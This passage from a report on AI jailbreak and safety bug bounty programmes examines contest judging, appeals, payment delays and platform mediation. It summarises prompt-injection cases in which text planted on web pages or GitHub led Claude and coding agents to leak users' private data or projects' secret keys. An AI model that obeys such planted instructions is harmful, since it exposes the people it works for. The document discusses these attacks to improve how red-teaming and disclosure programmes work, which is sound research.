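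Anthropic announced its rulings and the total payout three days after the contest closed, although it had only four complete successes to classify. It didn't publish when the winners received their money. HackerOne quotes only one participant, Asanova, who praised the contest, but a winner's praise is weak evidence of how fairly the judges treated everyone else.

### Appeals against an automated judge

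Some contests let entrants appeal to a person. The largest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the website of Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests in attacking AI systems. Almost 2,000 people tried to get AI agents built on 22 models to break their rules, for instance by disclosing somebody else's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

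Automated judges gave an immediate first verdict. Gray Swan's rules then let entrants request a review by human judges at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The company also gave entrants a document explaining the judging criteria, which they could consult before deciding whether to appeal.

This arrangement was more independent than most because sponsors didn't decide whether attacks on their own models had worked, and entrants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. Developers whose models were in the contest did help pay for it. Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* reports that the prize pool rose to $170,000 when the two companies joined. On 2 April, four days before the contest closed, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a co-judge. The institute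 probably joined too late to affect most verdicts, though it could have added staff for any remaining appeals.

It is hard to tell how well the appeals worked. The description of the judging in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* doesn't give the number of appeals or the share of appealed verdicts that the human judges overturned. Gray Swan's (2025) summary of results, published on 9 May, counts attempts, successes and prize money, but not appeals. A reversal rate of 2% would mean that entrants could mostly trust the automated judges, while 40% would suggest that many people who didn't appeal had lost points unfairly. The paper's authors work for Gray Swan and the UK institute, so this account also comes from the judges' side.

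After the contest, the team used a stricter automated judge to choose attacks for a public benchmark. Anthropic had done something similar in its private contest, where it paid at a lenient pass mark and also reported the results at a stricter one. This is a good way to avoid disputes, because the operator can be as strict as it likes in its research and still pay everyone who met the published standard.

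Gray Swan also ran a small contest at DEF CON in 2025, with four prizes of $250. An automated grader accepted or rejected each submission immediately. Entrants could appeal, but the company's staff and invited security experts would review appeals only after the event, and their decision was final. Reviewing appeals late made sense for a five-day contest with prizes for creativity, but it would work badly where entrants are paid for speed or need to know whether to keep improving an attack.

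One rule at that contest would have helped with Anthropic's borderline case. The model itself had to generate most of the harmful content, and material the entrant supplied in the prompt didn't count. Entrants could still dispute what counted as "most", but they knew the rule before they started.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another contest with automated scoring and human judges for appeals. Entrants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, and a program checked what the agent did next. For an attack to count, the agent had to carry out both the hidden instruction and the user's original task. This rule made verdicts easier to check, but an attack that stole the user's data and then crashed the agent would have failed, even though the user would have suffered the same loss.

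Giving everyone a human review is difficult when submissions are free and quick to make. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made 67,634 submissions. Of these, 8,648 succeeded and about 59,000 were rejected. If entrants had appealed against just 1% of the rejections and each review had taken five minutes, the judges would have needed about 49 hours.

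That contest reduced the need for judgement by having a program make part of the decision. In most scenarios, the program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking an important email as read. A language model then rated from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final message hid the action from the user, and how well the attack met any other criteria for that scenario. Every rating had to be above 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on experience from earlier contests and didn't tune it on data from this one. The program's checks gave entrants little to dispute, but 34 of the 41 scenarios depended at least partly on the language model's ratings. An entrant who scored 7 for concealment, and so fell just short, could reasonably have wanted a person to review the attempt.

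Not every organiser allows appeals. GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, states in the rules of its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* that its decisions are final and that it will not enter into correspondence about them. It may also change the judging criteria at any time without notice. Those terms would allow an overnight change like the one at DEF CON 2024, and the security engineer could not have obtained a better result by arguing his case.

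Gray Swan's contests also temporarily restrict what entrants may say. Under its general rules, entrants may not discuss or share jailbreaks until Gray Swan has awarded all of a contest's prizes, unless that contest has its own rule. At DEF CON 2025, the ban lasted at least 30 days after the contest closed. Someone who lost an appeal could therefore publish the rejected attack a month or so later and let others judge it.

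At the same event, Gray Swan applied its general policy of paying only people whose total winnings exceeded $100 and rolling smaller amounts over to future contests. An entrant who won $60 without any dispute would have had to win more than $40 in later contests before being paid, which could possibly take months.

### Differences from a permanent bounty

Contest organisers often have less reason to reject a claim than bounty operators do. Gray Swan awarded its $171,800 largely through leaderboards and prizes for speed and early successes, so accepting one more attack changed how the entrants shared the money but left the organiser's total cost about the same. A permanent bounty operator may owe up to $35,000 or $50,000 for each universal jailbreak it accepts. An operator could still judge honestly, but a contest with a fixed pool can't show how judges behave when each acceptance costs that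 much. The OLMo contest is a slightly better comparison because the panel didn't have to spend the whole pool and left $2,600 unspent, but its average payout was only $37 per report.

The size of the prize also affects how hard people contest a verdict. The $171,800 came to less than $3 for each successful attack. Most entrants who lost one of those verdicts would have done better to try another attack than to appeal, so a low number of complaints wouldn't prove that the judging was accurate. Larger prizes could make appeals more worthwhile. In *Latest News*, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge on 20 October 2026, which it calls its largest prize pool yet.

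Contests also avoid much of the argument about duplicates. On a leaderboard for total successes, two people can earn points with nearly the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their published figures, so changing one character would have made an attack count as new. An operator that promises to pay for "novel" jailbreaks needs a stricter test, or it would have to pay thousands of dollars again for a trivial edit.

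Contests also have an end date that every participant knows, so if the organiser hasn't named the winners a month later, many people will ask why. In a permanent programme, researchers submit on different days and wait separately. Anthropic's current rules also forbid participants to disclose who else is taking part, so a researcher whose report has been pending for ten weeks may be unable to find out whether that's normal.

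Anthropic's private contest is the closest match to today's jailbreak bounties because it used a fixed list of questions, a secret rubric and HackerOne. It was limited to two months, though, and the research team published the pass mark and total payout afterwards. Anthropic's current programme is open-ended and leaves the standard to the company's discretion. The company paid about $92,000 for partial successes under the contest's numerical rule, but a researcher can't assume that the same rule will apply to her report now.

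## Reported disputes and the public record of payments

There seems to be no dispute over a universal-jailbreak reward that both sides have publicly documented. Confidentiality agreements probably explain much of this. The best-documented disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about prompt injection, which researchers reported to ordinary security programmes before publishing what happened.

### A report that Anthropic closed within an hour

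On 25 October 2025, the security researcher Rehberger reported through HackerOne that planted text could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker. Anthropic closed the report an hour later. In his own account, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger quotes the company's reply that the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it was a matter of model safety. He considered it a security flaw because the product's default network settings made the theft possible.

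On 30 October, Rehberger added that Anthropic had confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed his report. He attributed the closure to a "process hiccup" that the company would work on. His account doesn't mention a reward.

This dispute was only about scope, as Anthropic's reply didn't question whether the attack worked. The mistake is understandable because Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, and a prompt injection also gets a model to do something it shouldn't. A triager who looked at the method would see a safety problem, even though the result was stolen data.

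SecurityWeek reports that after Rehberger published the attack, Anthropic told him the flaw was in scope. Publication may have prompted the reversal, though the order of events doesn't prove it. A participant in Anthropic's jailbreak programme couldn't have published an attack this way without breaking the programme's confidentiality rules.

Anthropic could also have rejected Rehberger's report if it had been unable to reproduce his attack. The attack worked on the first attempt, when he wasn't recording, and then failed for some time until he reworked it. If he had reported it after the first success, he would have had no recording, and Anthropic's staff would probably have seen only refusals when they tried it.

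### Three companies, one kind of flaw

Security engineer Aonan Guan found that text planted on the code-hosting site GitHub could make AI agents reveal the secret keys of the projects they worked on. He reported versions of the attack to Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped him test it on Google's and GitHub's agents. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his 15 April 2026 account, which quotes some of the companies' replies.

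GitHub first closed Guan's report as "informative". It told him that the issue was already known and posed no significant security risk, and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. The first and last reasons are hard to reconcile, because a company that knows about a flaw can usually reproduce it. GitHub may have known about the general weakness but failed to repeat Guan's particular attack.

Guan took apart the agent's published code instead of sending more transcripts, and showed GitHub that the code contained a filter meant to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub could not easily argue after that that the leak was acceptable behaviour. It reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. Like the security engineer at DEF CON, Guan got a better result by arguing with the people who had turned him down.

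GitHub still didn't concede that the finding was new. In its final message, it called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and described the $500 as a thank-you for a thoughtful report. GitHub changed its decision about payment without clearly changing its position on reproduction, severity or novelty, the three points in dispute.

Anthropic handled Guan's report more smoothly but paid less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the company received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive credentials. It could, so in November Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

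Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This could justify a low reward, since the company had never claimed that the tool would resist such attacks. But a researcher who sees a score of 9.4 would reasonably expect more than $100. Guan doesn't describe appealing the amount, so the case is better evidence of low pay than of a dispute.

Google paid $1,337, more than 13 times what Anthropic paid for the same general kind of attack, and credited five people. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the findings. The products and their defences differed, so the gap in payment doesn't show that anyone was underpaid, but Guan could hardly have predicted it.

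Guan mainly criticised the three companies for not issuing a public advisory or a CVE, the standard catalogue number that lets security software recognise a known flaw. People running an old version might therefore never learn that it was unsafe, even though the companies had paid Guan.

### When the operator says it already knew

Ayush Paul found a way to make Claude's web-browsing tool leak a user's name, home city and employer. In a 15 July post, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid Paul nothing, saying it had already found the flaw internally. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

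This dispute is over whether Paul's finding was new, and Willison's account of it is second-hand. He doesn't say when Anthropic found the flaw, received Paul's report or released the fix, so an outsider can't tell how long Anthropic had known about the flaw when Paul reported it.

Anthropic may well be right, because a company that builds a tool like this should be looking for the same weaknesses that outsiders look for. Paul has no easy way to check, though the company could show him a dated internal record with the technical details removed.

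The rule is also debatable. If Anthropic knew about the flaw but hadn't fixed it, Paul's report still showed the company that an outsider could find it, which is a good reason to fix it sooner. Microsoft's rules conflict on whether to pay in that situation.

### Two one-sided accounts

Because AI models can hallucinate, or invent plausible text, it can be unclear whether a reported leak happened at all. In *URGENT*, a report on Bugcrowd's website, a researcher claims that an AI product revealed another user's files, including health information. The report argues that staff can't easily distinguish a real leak from a hallucination when they first look at it. The researcher offers two explanations for the behaviour but acknowledges that nobody has verified it internally.

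This dispute is about whether the behaviour happened, and running the prompt again wouldn't settle it, because a second run might produce a different invented patient, or nothing. The operator could search its storage for the names and files in the transcript, but the researcher has no access to that storage and would have to take the operator's word for the result.

The other account, Clawdbytes' *Cross model context inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026), relays a complaint about delay from a researcher who goes by Malinor. Malinor says they reported a serious safety flaw in Claude on 17 February 2026 and had received no substantive response from Anthropic by 22 May, 94 days later. Malinor also reports trying 14 channels, including regulators, and getting no reply from the address to which Anthropic's automated system sends model safety reports.

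Clawdbytes relies on the researcher's own documentation, so its account is weak evidence about both the flaw and the delay. Anthropic might have judged the report invalid without saying so, or lost it among many others, and a researcher waiting for a reply couldn't tell which.

According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Anthropic opened a public form for universal jailbreaks in May 2025 and promised to contact submitters within seven days if their submission succeeded. Anyone who heard nothing for a week could infer a rejection, but not the reason. An automatic message saying "we reviewed this and it did not pass" would at least show that the report had not been lost.

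### Complaints about jailbreak rewards

The public complaints closest to a dispute over jailbreak rewards come from the first days of Anthropic's public contest in February 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that a fault in the contest's web page let some people advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, who advanced on screen but hadn't beaten the safeguards by Anthropic's definition. The contest had no cash prize yet, so no payment depended on the result.

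Others objected to the lack of a prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of having the community do its work "with no reward". Anthropic soon added prizes but didn't say whether the criticism was the reason.

We can learn little from these complaints about how operators treat people who claim $35,000 or $50,000. Public disputes are also a skewed sample. Rehberger and Guan could both explain their findings to a large audience, and both got at least part of the decision changed. Someone with a weaker case, or no readers, may give up, and researchers who were paid promptly have little reason to write about it. Reversals can also go against the researcher. Slashdot's *Google Told Researcher 'Nice Catch!' Then Denied Bug Bounty* describes a cloud-software report that Google praised and then, 11 days later, declined to pay for.

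### What the payment counts show

OpenAI's Bugcrowd pages show how many rewards it has paid and a recent average. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, Infosecurity Magazine, DIGIT and the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum recorded these figures at different times.

| When | OpenAI programme | Rewards so far | Average reward | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Security | 209 | Not given | eWeek |
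| Late March 2026 | Security | 409 | Not given | Infosecurity Magazine |
| A few days later | Security | 417 | $590.95 over three months | DIGIT |
| A few days later | Safety | 2 | $500 | DIGIT |
| June 2026 | Safety | 6 | $250 over three months | The forum essay |

An average of $250 is very low relative to the safety programme's maximum of $7,500, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes as the reward for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues with clear recommendations for a fix. The security programme's average was also low relative to its maximum, at under $600 when the maximum was $100,000. Most bounties probably pay many small rewards and very few large ones.

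The essay gives July 2025 as the safety programme's start date, but OpenAI announced it as a new public programme on 25 March 2026. The July date may be that of the private biology challenge OpenAI announced that month, or OpenAI may have run the safety programme privately before opening it to everyone.

The averages are weak evidence that the programme started privately. According to the essay, the minimum reward is $250, the same as the three-month average, so every reward in that period must have been exactly $250. But the two rewards that DIGIT recorded averaged $500. If OpenAI had paid them after the public launch, they would have kept the three-month average at $333 or more until late June. OpenAI may have paid them before the launch, or the essay's figures may date from the last days of June. Bugcrowd might also calculate the average differently.

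Six rewards would average two or three a month if the count starts in late March, but about one every two months if it starts in July 2025.

Even with the right date, the count wouldn't show how well the programme works. Suppose four libraries each run a bounty for their chatbots, and each library's public page shows six rewards paid in three months. The first library's bot is hard to break, and hundreds of skilled people have tried. The second library barely advertised its bounty and received only eight reports. The third received 300 reports, but most were about plays, and its rules cover only novels. The fourth received 300 reports within its rules and rejected nearly all of them because the bot had described the murderer without giving a surname.

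According to the essay, strong safeguards are the most likely explanation for OpenAI's low figures, but too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be minimising what it pays. The published figures fit all three explanations. The programme's narrow scope could also explain them, since OpenAI excludes jailbreaks.

A rising count of paid reports is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's security programme paid for 209 reports in its first two years and 200 in its third, so the annual rate nearly doubled. OpenAI had raised the maximum reward fivefold at the start of the third year, which may have attracted more researchers. It had also released more products, and it could have become more willing to pay for reports or written less secure code.

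Operators also have an interest in how people read these results. Anthropic writes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its first filters "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and cites a bounty as evidence. A strict grader would therefore save the company money and make its filters look stronger, so a count of accepted jailbreaks is hard to interpret without the grading standard. These incentives don't mean that Anthropic graded unfairly, and it did publish results at two pass marks.

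### Figures that would help

Google has published more than a count of rewards for its generative AI bounty. In the first year, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across Google's wider bounty programme. This suggests that Google wasn't unusually dismissive of AI reports, though it doesn't show what happened to the other five in six.

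An operator that pays for only six of 1,000 reports is not necessarily strict, because most of the reports may be worthless. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, amid a flood of inaccurate or fabricated reports written with AI.

People who try and fail usually submit nothing, so an operator also needs to count attempts. Of the 339 people who passed at least one question in Anthropic's public contest, four (about 1.2%) passed them all. Sharma and colleagues report that 13,960 people tried the contest, which lowers the success rate to about 0.03%. The larger group includes many people who were only curious, so neither percentage is definitive.

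An operator could publish the following figures once or twice a year without describing any attack.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Active researchers and attempts | Whether few rewards mean that few people tried |
| Submissions, with obvious junk counted separately | How many serious claims the operator judged |
| Rejections by reason: not reproduced, not harmful enough, out of scope, duplicate or already known | Whether scope, grading or novelty causes most rejections |
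| Median days to a decision, and the age of reports still open | Whether the operator is slow to decide |
| Median days from acceptance to payment | Whether the operator is slow to pay |
| Number and size of rewards, including partial ones | Whether a few large rewards hide many small ones |
| Appeals and reversals, by original reason | How often a second look changes the result |

The age of open reports is included because the median decision time can hide the worst delays. If an operator decides six reports within a week and leaves four unanswered for three months, the median for decided reports is still under a week. A report like Malinor's, if the account is accurate, wouldn't appear in that median.

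The operator would choose the labels in a breakdown of rejections, so if it wrongly marked good jailbreaks as "not harmful enough", the table would contain the same errors. Appeals would catch some of them, but few researchers may bother to appeal over $250. The operator could also have an outside expert regrade a random sample of rejected reports, including uncontested ones.

It would also need to define what counts as a reversal. Anthropic changed its decision on scope in Rehberger's case, but he mentions no reward. GitHub paid Guan but maintained that it had known about the flaw. If operators counted only changes in payment, they would include GitHub's case and might miss Anthropic's, so they should report changes in the reason for a decision separately from changes in payment.

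## How software bounty programmes handle disputes and late payment

Guan got paid by arguing with the people at GitHub who had rejected his report. If that fails, a researcher can often ask the platform to intervene. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty runs on HackerOne and OpenAI's safety bounty on Bugcrowd, so participants in either may be able to use the dispute procedures those platforms designed for software. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, goes further and offers binding arbitration.

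### What researchers complain about

Piao and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of bug hunters (people who look for software flaws for rewards) and found recurring complaints about delayed responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Academic researchers have also met inconsistent procedures and even hostility when they tried to report flaws. One team warned several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies didn't release a fix at the time.

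HackerOne writes in *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, its guide for operators, that most mediation requests come from researchers who have grown impatient because an operator missed its own published response time. Bugcrowd describes a similar problem, in which a researcher typically submits a bug, waits, leaves a comment that nobody seems to read, and finally contacts support.

Bugcrowd wrote this to promote a new feature, so it had a reason to make the old way look bad. HackerOne is more convincing because it blames its own paying customers, though it gives no figures. If HackerOne is right, operators could prevent most of these requests by answering on time, without changing any verdicts.

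### HackerOne's mediation

A researcher starts by commenting on her report to ask for an update. If nobody replies within five business days, HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* advises her to press the "Request mediation" button. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, she must do this within three months of the report's closure. If she only wants an update, she must also wait seven days after the last update.

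She also needs a "signal" above zero, which is HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. This requirement probably keeps out many people who send in junk, but it could also exclude jailbreak specialists. Someone who joined HackerOne only to attack an AI model may not have a positive score if the operator rejected their only report.

HackerOne can do less when an operator handles its own triage, and it warns that these cases may take longer. It doesn't mediate for unmanaged "Basic" programmes.

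A researcher can complain that the operator's decision conflicts with broad industry standards or that the operator broke a promise on its programme page. HackerOne's examples of broken promises include missing the operator's own deadline for replying, removing a website from scope after receiving a report about it, and paying less than the published minimum without an explanation.

HackerOne advises researchers to state the exact disagreement, cite the relevant rule and say what outcome they want. It also suggests mentioning similar reports that had different outcomes. A participant in a confidential jailbreak programme could rarely mention such reports, because she wouldn't know how the operator had judged anyone else's.

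The researcher's request triggers an email asking the operator to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the report, the researcher and the operator, and decides how far to escalate. Its customer success staff may press the operator, but only if HackerOne thinks the researcher's case deserves it. The mediation team can then contact everyone involved. The mediators have worked as security analysts, so they can assess technical arguments themselves.

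HackerOne sets no deadline for the outcome of a mediation request. In *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702*, from about 2022, it admitted that its response times to these requests needed work and said it had hired more staff.

If HackerOne's triage staff misjudged a report, its mediation team can ask them to correct the mistake. If the operator made the decision, HackerOne can offer recommendations but doesn't claim the power to overrule the operator.

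HackerOne can, however, pay the researcher from its own "Make It Right" fund when it believes that somebody handled a report incorrectly. This lets a researcher get some money even if the operator never admits a mistake. Researchers aren't entitled to this money, though, and HackerOne doesn't publish the amounts, so it's unclear whether the fund could cover much of a $35,000 jailbreak reward.

If mediation fails, a researcher still can't publish her report without the operator's permission. HackerOne applies this rule even to reports that an operator has closed as duplicates or not applicable. If she threatens to publish unless she receives a bounty, she could permanently lose her account.

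HackerOne also gives operators a dashboard that shows trends in the mediation requests against them, so it already collects some of the information about appeals that outsiders lack. In about 2022, HackerOne said it wanted to be more open about how often mediation succeeds, but its current mediation guides don't include a success rate.

### Bugcrowd's requests and appeals

Bugcrowd's *Request a Response* explains how a researcher can ask for an update, supply new information or request a re-evaluation of a decision. Researchers can make only two requests per report, including any they withdraw, and collaborators on a report share those two.

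Most disagreements go to Bugcrowd's staff. When Bugcrowd launched its request feature, researchers could ask its staff about reproducibility, scope, duplicates, priority or the reward, but could send operators only requests for an update or requests marked "other".

When Bugcrowd launched Request a Response, it promised a response within 48 to 96 hours. In *Request a Response Enhancements* (2025), Bugcrowd announced that requests would expire if nobody answered them within ten business days. Some requests had presumably gone unanswered for much longer than 96 hours, or the rule would have been unnecessary.

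When a request expires, the researcher can open another. But Bugcrowd doesn't say whether the expired request still counts towards the limit of two per report. If it does, an operator could use up both of the researcher's requests by ignoring them. The current guide doesn't cover expiry, so Bugcrowd may have dropped the rule.

Bugcrowd has also offered some researchers a formal appeal as a beta feature, according to a September 2025 version of its *Making an Appeal on a Submission*. Researchers could appeal once per report, within a year of submitting it, if they disagreed with its status, priority or reward. Bugcrowd would then assign the appeal to a senior engineer who had not handled the report.

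Bringing in a new reviewer is better than asking the same person to reconsider, because the new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend. Bugcrowd doesn't explain what happens if its engineer sides with the researcher and the operator still refuses to pay. A new reviewer may also be less useful for OpenAI's safety bounty, since OpenAI's own staff triage those reports and Bugcrowd's engineers may not have the evidence they need.

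If an operator accepts that a flaw exists but marks it "won't fix", Bugcrowd advises the researcher to explain why the flaw matters and wait up to 14 days for a reply before contacting support. The operator makes the final decision on whether to fix the flaw. Bugcrowd also asks researchers not to tweet their frustrations, although it acknowledges that doing so can get a company's attention.

### Mediation at Immunefi

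Immunefi's mediation is also non-binding, but an operator has more to lose by ignoring the result. In *Mediation*, Immunefi promises to contact whoever asked for help within 72 hours, excluding weekends. The two sides then stop writing to each other and send their arguments to Immunefi. For a technical dispute, an Immunefi triager assesses the flaw, and both sides receive the recommendation and its reasons at the same time.

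The operator can reject the recommendation, but it must still follow its own price list. For example, it can't pay the high-severity rate for a critical flaw, and Immunefi may remove an operator that does. If the operator disregards Immunefi's view of the flaw's validity, severity or minimum reward, the researcher may publish the report without restriction once the operator has fixed the flaw.

A researcher on HackerOne doesn't have this option. An Immunefi operator that underpays therefore risks having other researchers read the whole case.

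Immunefi's *Rules* also prohibit operators from closing a report without detailed reasons or calling it a duplicate without clear evidence. Immunefi can remove an operator that breaks the rules from the platform, and may announce the removal if the operator missed its deadlines. Researchers who break the rules, including by abusing mediation, can lose their accounts and payments.

### Binding arbitration

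If mediation doesn't settle the dispute within 60 days, the researcher may be able to take it to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation (LCAM). The researcher terms in Immunefi's *Safe Harbor* allow this only if the operator has offered arbitration in its programme. Otherwise, she has to go to court.

An operator that has offered arbitration can't withdraw the offer after a researcher submits her report. This prevents operators from advertising arbitration to attract researchers and then backing out when someone finds an expensive flaw.

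*LCAM Launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains the procedure. The arbitrator normally decides from documents, without a hearing, and must issue a final award within four months of being appointed. The arbitrator can ask Immunefi for the original bug report and can appoint a technical expert. LCAM publishes a redacted version of each award by default, so later researchers can see how arbitrators interpret the rules.

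For claims of up to £1 million, whoever brings the case pays a £150 registration fee and £7,500 for up to 20 hours of the arbitrator's work, roughly $10,000 in total. Immunefi says the high fee discourages frivolous cases. LCAM has provided a limited number of credits to cover the cost for some researchers and operators.

A researcher who has to pay the full fee and can't recover it would need at least a 29% chance of winning to break even on a $35,000 claim, or 20% on a $50,000 claim. She would lose money arbitrating a claim for $7,500, the maximum in OpenAI's public safety bounty, even if she were certain to win. If the arbitrator appoints an expert, she must pay for that too.

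In February 2025, 41 programmes on Immunefi offered this kind of arbitration, with combined bounties of more than $43 million. Immunefi's own bounty now offers it too, though the fee would take up a fifth of the maximum reward of $50,000.

Researchers can ask to stay anonymous, which may matter to those who fear retaliation. But Clifford Chance doubts that they could stay anonymous if the operator refused to pay and they had to ask a national court to enforce the award.

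### Funds set aside in advance

A researcher who wins a dispute may still not be paid if the operator has no money. In September 2023, Immunefi introduced vaults, accounts on a blockchain where operators can deposit money for bounties. The Block's *Immunefi launches on-chain vaults in first milestone to decentralizing bug bounty platform* (2023) reported that researchers could check whether a vault held enough money before submitting a report. One of the first users, SSV Network, deposited $1 million.

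When Immunefi launched its vaults, they didn't guarantee payment. Deposits were voluntary and operators had sole control of their vaults, so an operator could show researchers $1 million and withdraw it the next day.

Immunefi has since partly closed this gap. Its current terms stop an operator from withdrawing disputed funds while arbitration is under way. But mediation comes first and can last 60 days, and the terms don't mention a freeze during that time. An operator that expected to lose could apparently empty its vault before arbitration began.

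It is also unclear who would transfer the money after an award. Immunefi's terms make Immunefi responsible for enforcing awards from the vault, up to the amount held there, but when Immunefi announced arbitration, it said the operator would make the transfer. Clifford Chance points out that if the money moves automatically, it is unclear what happens when the loser later challenges the award or the arbitrator corrects it.

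### Paying on validation or after a fix

HackerOne has a standard for payment within a month, but operators choose whether to adopt it. *Security Page Updates*, by Evans, the platform's chief hacking officer, describes a "Fast Payment Commitment" that an operator can display on its page. The operator promises to pay within one month of receiving a report, so an operator that takes three months to decide breaks the promise even if it pays the day after deciding.

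Other HackerOne targets allow more delay. In its framework for running a good programme, HackerOne recommends that operators pay within 14 days of a "triggering event", which can be triage or the fix. It considers it better to pay as soon as a flaw passes triage. HackerOne doesn't enforce the framework, and its *Detailed Platform Standards*, which apply to operators by default, contain no payment deadline.

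The choice of payment trigger can change the wait by several months. The table below shows the latest day payment would be due, counting from submission. It assumes that triage takes ten days and that the fix then takes the longest time HackerOne suggests for its "competitive" programmes (90, 120 or 180 days, depending on severity).

| When the operator pays | Critical flaw | High severity | Medium or low severity |
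|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Within 14 days of triage | Day 24 | Day 24 | Day 24 |
| Under the Fast Payment Commitment | About day 30 | About day 30 | About day 30 |
| Within 14 days of the fix | Day 114 | Day 144 | Day 204 |

An operator may prefer to pay only after a fix, because a researcher who hasn't been paid has a strong reason to answer questions and help test it. But the researcher then has to wait for the operator's engineers, whose schedule she can't influence. A compromise is to pay in two parts. GitLab, for example, pays an initial bounty at triage.

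In its guide for researchers, HackerOne gives a timetable that puts payment about two weeks after submission. Later in the guide, it says that operators typically pay after confirming and resolving the flaw. Both statements may be true of different programmes, but a researcher who read only the timetable might think an operator was late when it was following its normal policy.

HackerOne also suggests that operators make up for long delays with a small bonus or some other gesture. In its sample message, an operator that has missed its target by ten days offers to praise the report in a review on the researcher's profile. The review costs the operator nothing, but a researcher who needs the money would probably prefer the bonus.

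If an operator has approved a payment but the money hasn't arrived, HackerOne directs the researcher to ordinary support. This is sensible, because resolving a failed bank transfer doesn't require security expertise. HackerOne reserves mediation for disagreements about the decision or the amount, and for operators and triagers who don't respond.

Immunefi lets operators pay nothing if they decide not to fix a flaw. An operator could abuse this by rejecting the report, waiting a few weeks and then quietly fixing the flaw. Immunefi explicitly prohibits such "stealth" fixes unless the operator pays the researcher in full.

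### Known flaws and new versions of old ones

Anthropic reportedly paid Paul nothing because it already knew about the flaw. Under HackerOne's framework, an operator should reject a report on these grounds only if it can show that it knew about the flaw before the researcher reported it. HackerOne accepts evidence such as a redacted screenshot or a written statement with the date of discovery and an internal reference number.

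HackerOne also suggests a time limit on treating reports as duplicates. If an operator has left a critical flaw unfixed for more than 90 days, it can treat a new report of that flaw as a fresh finding or pay part of the bounty, such as half. The suggested limit is 180 days for high-severity flaws and 365 days for all others. This gives operators a reason to act on known flaws, because ignoring them gradually becomes more expensive.

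When the same flaw appears in many places, the usual standard is to pay in full for the first three reports that reveal the pattern, after which the programme may give one bonus for the rest. If a library's website leaked private data through 40 pages, a researcher who reported each page separately would get three full rewards and perhaps a bonus, because the library could fix all 40 together.

The standard for bypasses would be harder to apply to jailbreaks. If an operator blocks only the text that a researcher used in an attack, and she gets through again by changing it, HackerOne treats the second attack as a new finding that earns the same bounty. The company adds that the operator should fix the underlying flaw.

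AI companies often respond to a jailbreak by training a filter to catch it. Under HackerOne's standard, a researcher who got past the new filter by rewording her prompt could claim the full prize again. That could be fair if she had to find a new approach. But a software company can end these payments by fixing the code, while an AI company may have no complete fix. It would need to limit repeat payments or set a clear test of how different a new attack must be to qualify for the full prize.

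### More reports for the same reviewers

In 2026, a surge in AI-generated reports made it harder for operators to respond quickly. Hale linked this surge to GitHub's decision in July to split its bounty into public and private schemes. GitHub had already warned that response times could vary because its team is small and receives many reports.

A short surge in reports can delay reviews for months. Suppose a team can review 50 reports a week and normally receives 40. For three weeks, the number it receives quadruples to 160, similar to the rise that Bugcrowd saw in March. At the end of the surge, 330 reports are waiting. If the team reviews them in order, someone who submits a report that day waits almost seven weeks. Even if new reports immediately return to 40 a week, the team needs 33 weeks to clear the backlog.

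GitHub has responded by asking for better evidence. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub urges researchers to build a working proof of concept before submitting a report, and says one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. It also announced changes to how it rewards low-risk findings, such as an unexploitable gap in the documentation that GitHub decides to correct.

These changes should shorten the queue for people with strong reports. They could also cause more arguments over severity, since more money will depend on whether GitHub thinks a valid finding poses a meaningful risk.

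The platforms are also trying to keep AI-generated text out of disputes. HackerOne asks people requesting mediation not to paste in long chatbot-written descriptions of possible impact. Limits on complaints, such as Bugcrowd's two requests per report, also protect reviewers' time, but they apply to honest researchers with complicated cases as well as to people who send in junk.

Requiring working evidence helps less with jailbreaks, because a chatbot could invent convincing transcripts in seconds. Operators can check the transcripts against server logs, but somebody still has to grade the answers. Private programmes limit the number of reports by screening applicants first, which also excludes people who have good attacks but no track record.

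### OpenAI raises its rewards

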